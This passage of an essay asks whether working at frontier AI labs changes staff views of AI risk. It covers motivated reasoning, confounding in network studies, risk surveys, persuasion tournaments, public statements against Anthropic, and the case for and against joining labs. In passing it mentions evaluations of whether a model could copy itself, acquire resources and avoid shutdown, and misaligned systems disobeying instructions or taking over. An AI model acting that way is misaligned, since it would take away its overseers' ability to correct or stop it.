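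### Beliefs that drift towards the rewarded action

Industrial selection works on people whose views stay fixed, but Kulveit thinks rewards also change views. In this account, people's desires for money, status and influence affect their beliefs, and repeatedly turning down rewards is tiring. Few people will knowingly do something terrible for money, so their beliefs shift until the rewarded action seems harmless or even helpful.

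Kulveit calls this an "epistemic distortion field" and distinguishes it from ordinary excuse-making, in which a person invents a justification but may still sense that something is wrong. In a distortion field, the person's unspoken beliefs shift too. Intelligence does not protect against this, because clever people invent better justifications. The effect also spreads as others rely on the distorted judgments.

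A commenter called John, who reported being able to earn perhaps ten times as much by working on AI capabilities, replied that a few million dollars were not worth a greater chance of dying. John agreed that Kulveit's description fit most people, but saw the pull of mainstream status as a trap people can learn to notice. Another commenter rejected the claim that everyone rationalises and thought it odd to suggest that resisting might be unhealthy. Kulveit worried that many people resist by letting the fear of doom overrule all their other desires, which is hard on them and bad for careful thinking. Kulveit would rather change the rewards than depend on self-sacrifice.

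A co-lead of PauseAI Germany, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, had given up a paid job and didn't experience this as a sacrifice. They guessed that most people would need more than four years of practices such as meditation to feel the same way. Ngo agreed with most of Kulveit's claims, but was writing mainly for the few people who could already resist the incentives, or nearly could. Ngo hoped that small groups which gave people credit for refusing jobs would be more effective in the long run.

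Sam, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check, conceded that many distortions make lab work look better than it is. For example, people can see the effects of what they do more easily than the effects of what they don't do. As a test, Sam suggested asking whether you would be glad if every AI developer could read your research. If you would, you probably aren't doing it just to help your employer win. But Sam also admitted to publishing less than before, partly because some of the work would help competitors or reveal private details of Anthropic's training. The test can therefore detect only one kind of rationalisation, and Sam acknowledged that there could be others.

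These are all people's accounts of their own and their colleagues' thinking, and motivated reasoning is hard to notice in oneself. A record made at the time, such as a vote on a post, is better evidence. Ngo had voted strongly against an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and noticed this when rereading it while writing *What just happened?*. Ngo now thinks the reason was fear of alienating OpenAI, but that explanation is a later reconstruction by someone who has since turned against the labs.

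### Why outsiders can't easily tell the mechanisms apart

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, consider why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him (influence). The two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that also leads them to jump off bridges (sorting). Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying (a common cause). Stopping Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example influenced him. Similarly, rules that restrict moves to labs would protect people's beliefs only if the moves were changing them.

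The difficulty comes from unrecorded traits. Suppose people differ in how much they trust technology companies, and that this trust affects both whom they work with and how risky they think AI is. A colleague's risk estimate last year is then a clue to the colleague's level of trust, and so to yours, because people with similar levels tend to work together. Since your trust helps predict your estimate this year, the colleague's old estimate will predict your new one even if the two of you have never discussed AI.

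Controlling for each person's earlier estimate doesn't solve this, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. Shalizi and Thomas show that recovering the effect of influence from such data requires either strong assumptions or measuring enough of the hidden trait to capture the part that shapes people's views or the part that shapes whom they associate with. Observation alone therefore leaves open whether influence is absent, weak or strong.

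Even if nonprofit estimates follow lab estimates more closely than the reverse, that doesn't prove that nonprofits are copying labs. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence in it and still found one-way patterns. These can arise when the apparent leaders differ from the followers in the hidden trait and the trait's effect on behaviour varies from person to person.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If people with similar backgrounds work together and copy one another's opinions, background will predict their opinions even if it doesn't shape those opinions. An observer might conclude that engineers are naturally less worried than philosophers, when people in each group had only picked up their colleagues' views.

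In the numerical examples above, sorting left the labs' recruits at 20% and the nonprofits at 36.7%, and the public heard an average of 25.6% when it heard the recruits three times as often. If the two groups instead get equal attention but influence each other, with the same weights of 0.1 and 0.2 as before, they eventually agree on 25.6%. A journalist who knew only the average could not tell whether everybody had changed their mind or nobody had.

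### Records that would separate them

The most useful data would be the same people's risk views before and after a move, alongside the views of similar people who stayed. The mechanisms would then leave different traces:

| Mechanism | Before the move | After the move | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Future movers already differ from stayers | The difference stays the same | Who applied, and whom the lab chose |
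| Deference | No difference needed | Movers shift towards their new colleagues | Whether they shift most towards those they work with closely |
| Motivated reasoning | A shift may begin once the person wants the job | Movers shift towards views that favour the employer | Whether people with more equity shift further |
| Private information | No difference needed | Movers may shift either way | Whether their forecasts become more accurate |
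| Common cause | No difference needed | Movers and stayers shift together | Whether the shift follows a public event |

Suppose movers' average estimate of AI risk falls from 30% to 22%, while the average among similar people who stayed falls from 30% to 26%. The stayers' four-point drop suggests that something affected both groups. If the two groups would have changed equally without the move, the move could explain at most the other four points of the movers' drop.

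That condition is hard to meet. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that ruling out hidden similarities takes extremely rich and expensive data. People who turned down a lab's offer would make a better comparison than nonprofit staff in general because, like the people who accepted, they were interested enough to apply and the lab wanted them. But they may have turned it down because they were already becoming more worried, so researchers would need several risk estimates from each person before the offer. The earliest should come before the person has thought of applying, since Kulveit's account suggests that beliefs start shifting as soon as the job becomes attractive.

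Private information and motivated reasoning would be the hardest to tell apart, because people would encounter both inside the lab. Researchers could ask people who move and people who stay for forecasts that events will soon settle, such as what a model will be able to do in six months. Better forecasts after a move would suggest that people had learned something, but wouldn't prove that they had become better judges of catastrophe, because nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe in the same way. Researchers would also have to keep individual answers from employers, or people would say only what they felt safe saying.

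The small number of people involved is a further limit. Anthropic's published rate implies that it has hired about 70 former fellows, so a study might compare them with 70 similar people who went elsewhere. If individual estimates typically move up or down by about 15 points for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a standard error of 15 × √(2/70), or about 2.5 points. The study could reliably detect only effects well above five points, so it would probably miss the four-point effect in the example.

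## Whether risk views differ by employer

Nobody has published records of people's views on AI risk before and after they changed employers, which would show whether employers change those views or people choose employers who already share them. The available evidence consists of a few surveys of people's views at a single time, two experiments on whether argument changes their risk estimates, and what lab staff have publicly said, signed or paid for. Even a clear gap between lab and nonprofit staff wouldn't prove that employers change people's views, because people's choice of employer alone could produce that gap.

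### One small survey from 2021

Only one survey appears to report AI risk estimates by organisation, and it is more than five years old. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, or who had recently left OpenAI. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied, a response rate of about 38%. The 117 is approximate because Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, posted the survey in an OpenAI channel of 85 people and then guessed how many of them worked on long-term AI risk.

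The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The second asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The average answers were about 30% and 40%. The spread was enormous: on the second question, one person answered 2% and another 96%. Bensinger later broke down the answers to that question:

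| Group | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | some of the 22 below | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 40% | 30% |

Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, so OpenAI is the only lab in the data. At least six of the 22 people worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so at most 16 worked at OpenAI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy combined.

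OpenAI's average is the lowest in the table and MIRI's is by far the highest, but individual answers don't divide neatly between labs and nonprofits. Five of the six people from the Future of Humanity Institute, a university institute, answered about 10–15%, which is well below OpenAI's median and among the lowest answers in the survey.

MIRI also accounts for much of the apparent split. If five of the 22 worked at OpenAI, the nonprofit and university staff would average 41% with MIRI included and 30% without it, against OpenAI's 21%. More than half of the 20-point gap would then come from the five people at MIRI. If answers within a group typically vary by about 25 points, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of 25 × √(2/5), or about 16 points, so the remaining nine-point gap could easily be chance. MIRI's lead of more than 50 points over the other 22 is much harder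 to explain by chance.

The date also matters, because Bensinger surveyed OpenAI only a few months after Amodei's group and Christiano had left. If they were more worried than the people who stayed, their departure would have lowered OpenAI's average without anyone changing their mind. Bensinger had also written directly to people who had recently left the company. Their answers would be more useful than anyone else's for studying movement, but the published results don't separate them from the rest.

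Respondents also interpreted the questions differently. One who answered 50% to the second question added that their answer would fall to about 15% under the most plausible narrow reading. This difference of about 35 points is several times the gap between OpenAI and the other organisations when MIRI is excluded.

The survey did show that people inside the community can misjudge what their colleagues think. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute would assign a probability above 10% to a risk similar to the one in the first question. Only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those employers (58%) gave an answer above 10%. Bensinger attributed the difference partly to changes in the field since 2017.

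### Other surveys, and the missing one

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) covered a similar population nine months earlier. It was sent to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. None of the organisations it lists is a frontier lab. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

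Their question covered the misuse of AI as well as accidents, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question, but the median was 20 points lower. One likely reason is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The form may also have lowered the answers, since it offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger had let people write in any number, but some respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. Since two surveys of the same small community differed this much, comparing lab staff in one survey with nonprofit staff in another would be worthless.

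People may also adjust their answers to suit their listeners. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one forecaster recalled unintentionally giving unusually low odds of powerful AI arriving within ten years to people whom high odds might put off, and noticing only after two such conversations. If this is common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's survey did, but earlier anonymous surveys on similar questions produced much lower figures than his, so it isn't clear how much people understate their estimates in public.

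No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the risk estimates of people at labs, nonprofits and universities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest in subject, but it mainly compares experts with different outlooks on AI, regardless of employer. Such a survey would be useful mainly because Anthropic, which was just starting in 2021, has since hired a large part of the community.

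Such a survey would also need a high response rate. If individual answers again vary by about 25 points, it would need roughly 100 people on each side to detect a ten-point gap reliably. That is nearly everyone in the 2025 count of safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or about a quarter of the staff in Olson's larger count.

### Whether argument changes people's estimates

If contact with colleagues changes people's views of AI risk, bringing together people who disagree should also have some effect on their views. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has tried this twice.

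The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI or other threats to humanity, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win money for persuading others as well as for forecasting well. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, and the disagreement over AI was the largest in the tournament.

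In 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group of 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. All the worried participants were AI experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent about two months reading, arguing and looking for the reasons they disagreed. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

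Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer to the best of these questions would, on average, close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon disaster might come and what form it would take.

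Neither experiment compared lab staff with nonprofit staff, but both suggest that a few good arguments from lab colleagues would not rid a nonprofit researcher of their fear of AI. In terms of DeGroot's averaging model, participants gave the other side's opinion very little weight. A new employee has reasons to give it more, since the other side now includes their manager and friends, and they will hear its opinion for years. They may also own shares in the company. The institute paid its participants to argue well but could not reproduce these conditions.

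### What lab staff sign and pay for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories. Nobody in the leadership of those three companies signed, though the chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese developer, did.

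Fifteen signatures from three companies is very few, whether or not the signatories worked on safety. But that doesn't mean everyone else at the labs thinks superintelligence is safe. Someone could fear it and still think a ban is unworkable, or support a ban and not want to tell their employer.

A more recent statement, about the pace of frontier AI development, drew a very different response. By late July 2026, 533 people at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI had signed it. They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The two statements make different requests, so comparing their signature counts can't show whether employees changed their minds between 2025 and 2026. The newer counts do show that hundreds of lab employees will sign a statement about AI development when their leaders sign it too. Even then, almost a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld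 their names, so counts of public signatures probably leave out many people who agree.

Political donations are a better test of disagreement with an employer, because they cost money and American campaign records generally name the donor's employer. Alex Bores, who supported the right of US states to pass AI safety laws, ran in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress in June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found that the OpenAI employees who donated most had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing the campaign. Their politics were closer to those of Anthropic, where staff and executives donated to the same side.

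The donations are evidence that working at OpenAI doesn't make people adopt its president's view of regulation. They also show that some staff will oppose a boss in public. But the largest donors at a company aren't typical employees, and someone without a high estimate of extinction risk might still support state laws because of deepfakes or job losses.

The apparent unity among Anthropic's staff is harder to interpret. They may have joined because they already favoured regulation, or come to favour it while working there. Those who disagree with Amodei may not have donated, in which case they would not appear in donation records.

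### Alarm inside Anthropic

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two employees who remained at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what he had said, Fortune (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and put the chance of this happening in the next ten years above 10%. He also conceded that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

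Hubinger's estimate includes a time frame, which Benton's summary of it left out. Like the 2022 tournament, it concerns human extinction caused by AI. His figure is more than three times the median AI expert's in the tournament, even though it covers only ten years instead of almost eighty. AI had advanced a great deal in the four years between the two estimates, and Hubinger may be unusual at Anthropic. Still, he is a senior employee who expressed more worry about extinction than most outside experts did in the tournament, and he did so publicly while the company was preparing to sell shares.

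Benton vouches for Hubinger's sincerity, noting that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone made money from large language models. If so, Hubinger was already worried when he joined Anthropic, as we would expect if people's existing views influence where they work. But without a dated record of his estimates, nobody can tell whether the job changed them.

Amodei sounds less alarmed than Hubinger. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, recounts a television interview from the same month in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares writes that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he called the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". Soares is a committed critic, and "not all that high"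 could mean 5% or 20%. The difference in wording could reflect a real disagreement between Amodei and Hubinger, or only that one is a chief executive speaking on television and the other a researcher writing online. Either way, a survey that recorded one figure for "Anthropic's view" would miss this difference.

Soares's main complaint is about conduct. He accepts that the leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance of disaster. Their defence, as he describes it, is that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure what someone in that position should do, but he thinks anyone who races for that reason has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic isn't doing so.

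Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar argument about legislation. Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years and wants governments to start with laws that make companies disclose more, then use that evidence to shape stricter rules later. He worries that detailed rules written too early would be "safety theater". The Transformer article accepts his forecast and argues that it undermines his policy, because governments won't have time to pass the stricter rules. The critic and the chief executive agree on how soon the danger could arrive but disagree about what to do.

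### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The charge about pledges refers to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its responsible scaling policy, its published rule tying further development to safety tests (Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

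The statement began with a single nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. In a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisation described itself as joining a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

The statement's website lists about 90 of them. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with several leading mathematicians. Many others run safety nonprofits, including Soares, the leaders of several PauseAI groups, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

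Nobody on that list names a frontier lab as their current employer, but a few used to work at one. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, signed as chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, and Gretchen Krueger signed as a former OpenAI researcher. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the lab xAI, now runs another AI company, so his signature might reflect rivalry as well as concern.

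The list also names nobody from METR, Redwood Research, ARC or RAND. METR and Redwood have staff who work inside labs, while most of the safety groups on the list campaign or do policy work. This could mean that working closely with a lab makes a nonprofit's views milder, or makes it more cautious about losing access. It could equally mean that people who think labs can be improved choose to work with them, or that the organisers asked their own friends first. The names alone can't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that a survey should ask nonprofit staff how closely their employer works with the labs, because a plain comparison of labs with nonprofits would put METR and PauseAI in the same group.

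The statement is a poor measure of how dangerous its signatories think AI is. It contains no probability, and a signatory who wants AI built faster presumably estimates the risk very differently from Soares. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". They share an objection to Anthropic's conduct. Hubinger shares much of Soares's fear of extinction but works for Anthropic, which Soares condemns, so a person's estimate of the risk is also a poor guide to whether they would sign.

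Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, but it had defended its record two months earlier, after Coxon's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy. This defence compares Anthropic with other companies, so it doesn't address the charge that the whole race is reckless.

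The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had made the case for and against Anthropic in October, before the statement came out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands, some of them costly, and a relatively strong safety culture that is probably still inadequate. Mowshowitz's verdict depends largely on how hard the technical problem is. If careful work by people who care about safety can solve it, Anthropic looks good despite its faults. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever lab is ahead.

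## The case for joining a lab, and the objections

Many people who are frightened of AI work for the companies that build it. The usual argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not worried people help.
2. Some protective work is possible only at a frontier lab, or goes much better there.
3. One more worried person on the staff changes what the lab does.
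4. The good this person does outweighs the help they give to the race between labs.

Someone can accept all four without thinking that the labs are safe. In the post announcing his move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company try. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and it relied on getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem.

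He joined because he thought helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave might be the most useful thing he could do, and he wanted to find out by trying it. He also wanted a closer look at an industry he had been writing about from a distance.

### Whether someone else would build it

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else will build it otherwise. He doesn't think new medicines or economic growth currently justify the risk.

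Holden Karnofsky has defended this premise in more detail. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, moved to the Carnegie Endowment, and in 2025 joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. That July he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that people misread the AI race as a coordination problem. They assume that every company would like to slow down but can't risk doing it alone, so anyone who races makes things worse, like someone who drops litter. Karnofsky accepts that reasoning about litter, but he argued that too many AI companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risk or are willing to run it. If Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shared his fears refused to work at an AI company, he expected progress to slow only slightly.

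Carlsmith makes a similar point in terms of decision theory. One school of thought holds that you should act on the policy you would want everyone who reasons like you to follow. But a competitor who plans to go ahead regardless doesn't reason like you, so your restraint gives you no reason to expect theirs.

This is a good argument against expecting much from one lab stopping alone. It doesn't show that governments couldn't stop all of them, and both men want governments to act. Karnofsky saw no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy. His "slightly" is also a guess. He concedes that the industry would lose talent if every worried person left, and says he would welcome slower progress, all else equal. He still thinks their departure would be bad overall, because the people who remained would care less about safety. That conclusion depends on how much the worried people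 achieve at the labs.

### The charge of moderate accelerationism

Critics in the safety community have called Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders "moderate accelerationists". They mean that these researchers set out to make AI safe but repeatedly chose to speed up its development. Much of the evidence comes from journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which covers the group's years at OpenAI.

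In 2019 OpenAI was about to receive a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips from Microsoft, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. A few dozen chips counted as large scale then, and some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that his team had time to make it safe before less careful competitors caught up.

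OpenAI instead opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, which wasn't what Amodei had intended. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta and several Chinese companies became interested in them. Competitors could also read the "scaling laws" that four of Anthropic's future founders had published that January, which described how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters.

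Hao concludes that no other company or investor was ready to put unlimited money into this approach until after ChatGPT. If so, the claim that someone else would do it anyway was doubtful in 2019, though it is much more believable now, partly because people acted on it.

Defenders often reply that a slower start would have been more dangerous. Chips would have kept improving and piling up, so progress would have leapt suddenly once someone built large models. Critics answer that using more chips also leads manufacturers to produce more of them. Both effects seem real, and nobody has shown which is larger.

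The critics see the same pattern at Anthropic. In March 2023 the company wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A month later, the press obtained its pitch to investors, which described a plan to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In 2024 Anthropic opposed the original version of a California safety bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. It gave weak support to an amended version, which the governor vetoed.

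The history counts most against the idea of racing ahead to gain time for safety later. That plan required control over when OpenAI released its models, which Amodei's group didn't have. The history is less useful to a researcher choosing a job today, because Anthropic's rivals already know how to train large models, whether or not the researcher joins Anthropic. But it is a reason to be suspicious when a lab says it must build the next, more dangerous system in order to make it safe.

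### Work that needs a lab

The second premise is easier to defend, at least for some jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists what a safety researcher gains by moving to a lab: stronger models and collaborators, more computing power and information, and better infrastructure for experiments. Someone who designs a company's safety rules also works with the people who must follow them. Other jobs, such as protecting a lab's models from theft, hardly exist outside labs. According to the guide, people in such jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

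Karnofsky told Wiblin that a competitive lab can help in three ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for other companies to copy, tell the world what the most powerful models can do, and attract staff by being responsible, which forces rivals to improve.

Karnofsky compared the first of these to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners once spent much of their effort persuading individuals to become vegan. They had far more success when they asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, since the companies disliked protests and the change was cheap. He thought companies had kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more. He admitted that this approach improves a situation but doesn't fix it.

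The comparison also shows the limits of the approach. Karnofsky thinks many of Anthropic's competitors don't care much about the risk, so they will copy a safety measure only if it requires little sacrifice. Pausing development would require a large one. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing something that would badly hurt its business, although he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race. A safety-minded lab could do a lot of good if measures that require little sacrifice are enough to prevent a catastrophe, but otherwise the people inside may be perfecting things that don't address the main danger.

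Carlsmith raises a related doubt about his own job. The document he went to work on describes how Claude should behave, but most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions. Writing a rule against taking over the world is easy compared with getting an AI system to follow it. He has some sympathy with this objection, but still thought the work was worth trying because AI systems will have more and more influence on society and his background in philosophy suits the task. His best case for needing to be inside a lab therefore concerns work that he concedes may not address the risk he fears most.

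Outsiders can also get some of what a lab offers without joining it. The METR staff embedded at Anthropic still work for a nonprofit. The arrangement is new and covers few people, but it weakens the claim that anyone who needs to see inside a lab has to be employed by it.

### What one more worried employee changes

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a lab's culture or decisions, though it regards any such influence as a bonus. It says complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will probably make no difference in many cases, and could backfire.

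OpenAI's staff have shown that employees can have enormous power. When the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in late 2023, employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. The employees had used their power against the people responsible for holding the company to its mission. The following spring, several senior safety researchers resigned, reportedly because the company hadn't given them the computing power it had publicly promised.

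80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* is more hopeful. It tells people at frontier labs that they have rare influence which may soon disappear, and refers to dozens of current and former employees who have used theirs. It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees objected to the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two are Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both had their influence after they left, so they are evidence that experience at a lab is useful afterwards, which is a different claim from saying that people have rare influence while they work there.

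One reader of Carlsmith's post noted that many Anthropic employees seem to agree with him about the danger, but that their view doesn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. If so, adding another worried person to the staff may not change much unless that person controls something specific. Carlsmith hoped to improve one document that Anthropic uses to shape its models, which he could do even without changing a colleague's mind.

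### Weighing the good against the help to the race

Carlsmith first considers the objection that Anthropic does more harm than good, and that people shouldn't work for organisations that do. He thinks the company probably does more good, because of what a leading lab can contribute to safety research, industry standards and public understanding of the risk. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He concedes that this thought experiment can mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, and that he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

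He adds that working at Anthropic could be right even if the company does net harm. A new employee normally strengthens what the organisation is already doing, so the default assumption should be that joining a harmful company does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He says he would think Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic, were right to work there either way.

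Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the good outweighs the harm. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours points out that the NeurIPS machine learning conference had around 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, one person working for five years brings the field's progress forward by about seven hours.

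Converting this into a change in risk requires some invented numbers. If an extra year for safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, losing seven hours raises it by about 0.002 points. If 100 safety researchers at a lab together lower the chance by five points, each contributes 0.05 points on average, or about 30 times the harm. But someone good enough for a frontier lab might speed up AI progress as much as 50 average conference authors. In that case the harm rises to about 0.08 points, which is more than the 0.05-point benefit, so joining increases the risk overall.

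Safety researchers probably speed up AI progress less than engineers who make models more powerful, but they do speed it up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It is widely considered a safety technique, but it also made language models more useful, and 80,000 Hours says it arguably accelerated the whole field.

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that the harm can be dismissed because someone else would have taken the job. A company usually offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best, and labs that pay so much and hire so fast are evidently short of good people. Also, if a replacement would do the harmful part of the work just as well, they might do the protective part just as well too, and there would be little reason to join.

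### Restraint, talent, distortion and endorsement

Another objection is that people should try to restrain AI development, which they can do best from outside the labs, because companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but replies that a pause is mostly useful for buying time to make AI safe, so somebody has to do the safety work. Labs can also help bring about restraint by testing for danger, publishing what they find and supporting regulation.

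His reply works for people whose skills suit technical research, but is less convincing for someone who would contribute mainly by campaigning. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, Carlsmith said he was unsure what kind of public support should be required before lifting a ban, and might still sign, though he supports the right kind of global prohibition. Some Anthropic employees did sign, so working there evidently didn't rule it out.

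Carlsmith concedes more to the complaint that Anthropic already has too much of the community's talent. This concentration could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the whole field exposed if one organisation goes wrong. He sees some benefit in having many like-minded colleagues, and thought his particular job was much better done at Anthropic. Otherwise he offers no rebuttal, and describes himself as "mostly just biting the bullet". A nonprofit could fairly reply that almost everyone Anthropic hires can say their own case is special.

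He also accepts that the job might distort his views, because people absorb opinions from those around them and he would have a financial stake in the company's success. As protection, he had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with one another. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. Outsiders can compare his later views with the published ones, though they can't tell from this whether a change came from evidence or from pressure.

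Some people who advised 80,000 Hours shared this worry and warned against lab jobs because new employees may change their minds for reasons they wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely at companies that are somewhat concerned about the risk. It recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that you don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

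The remaining objection is that when someone known for worrying about AI risk joins a lab, the public will trust the lab more than it should. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to prevent this, though most people who hear about his move will never read the qualifications in it. He also arranged to keep writing freely on most subjects after he joined. He said that he didn't endorse everything Anthropic had done. He thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than its typical employee, and would probably push harder for regulation. But he conceded that his choice was some evidence about the lab, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors.

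Organisations that recommend lab jobs face a version of this problem. In a discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a reader asked 80,000 Hours about the good reputation its recommendations might give the big labs. The person who runs its job board has said elsewhere that a listing isn't an endorsement of the employer, but job-seekers may still take it as one.

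### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

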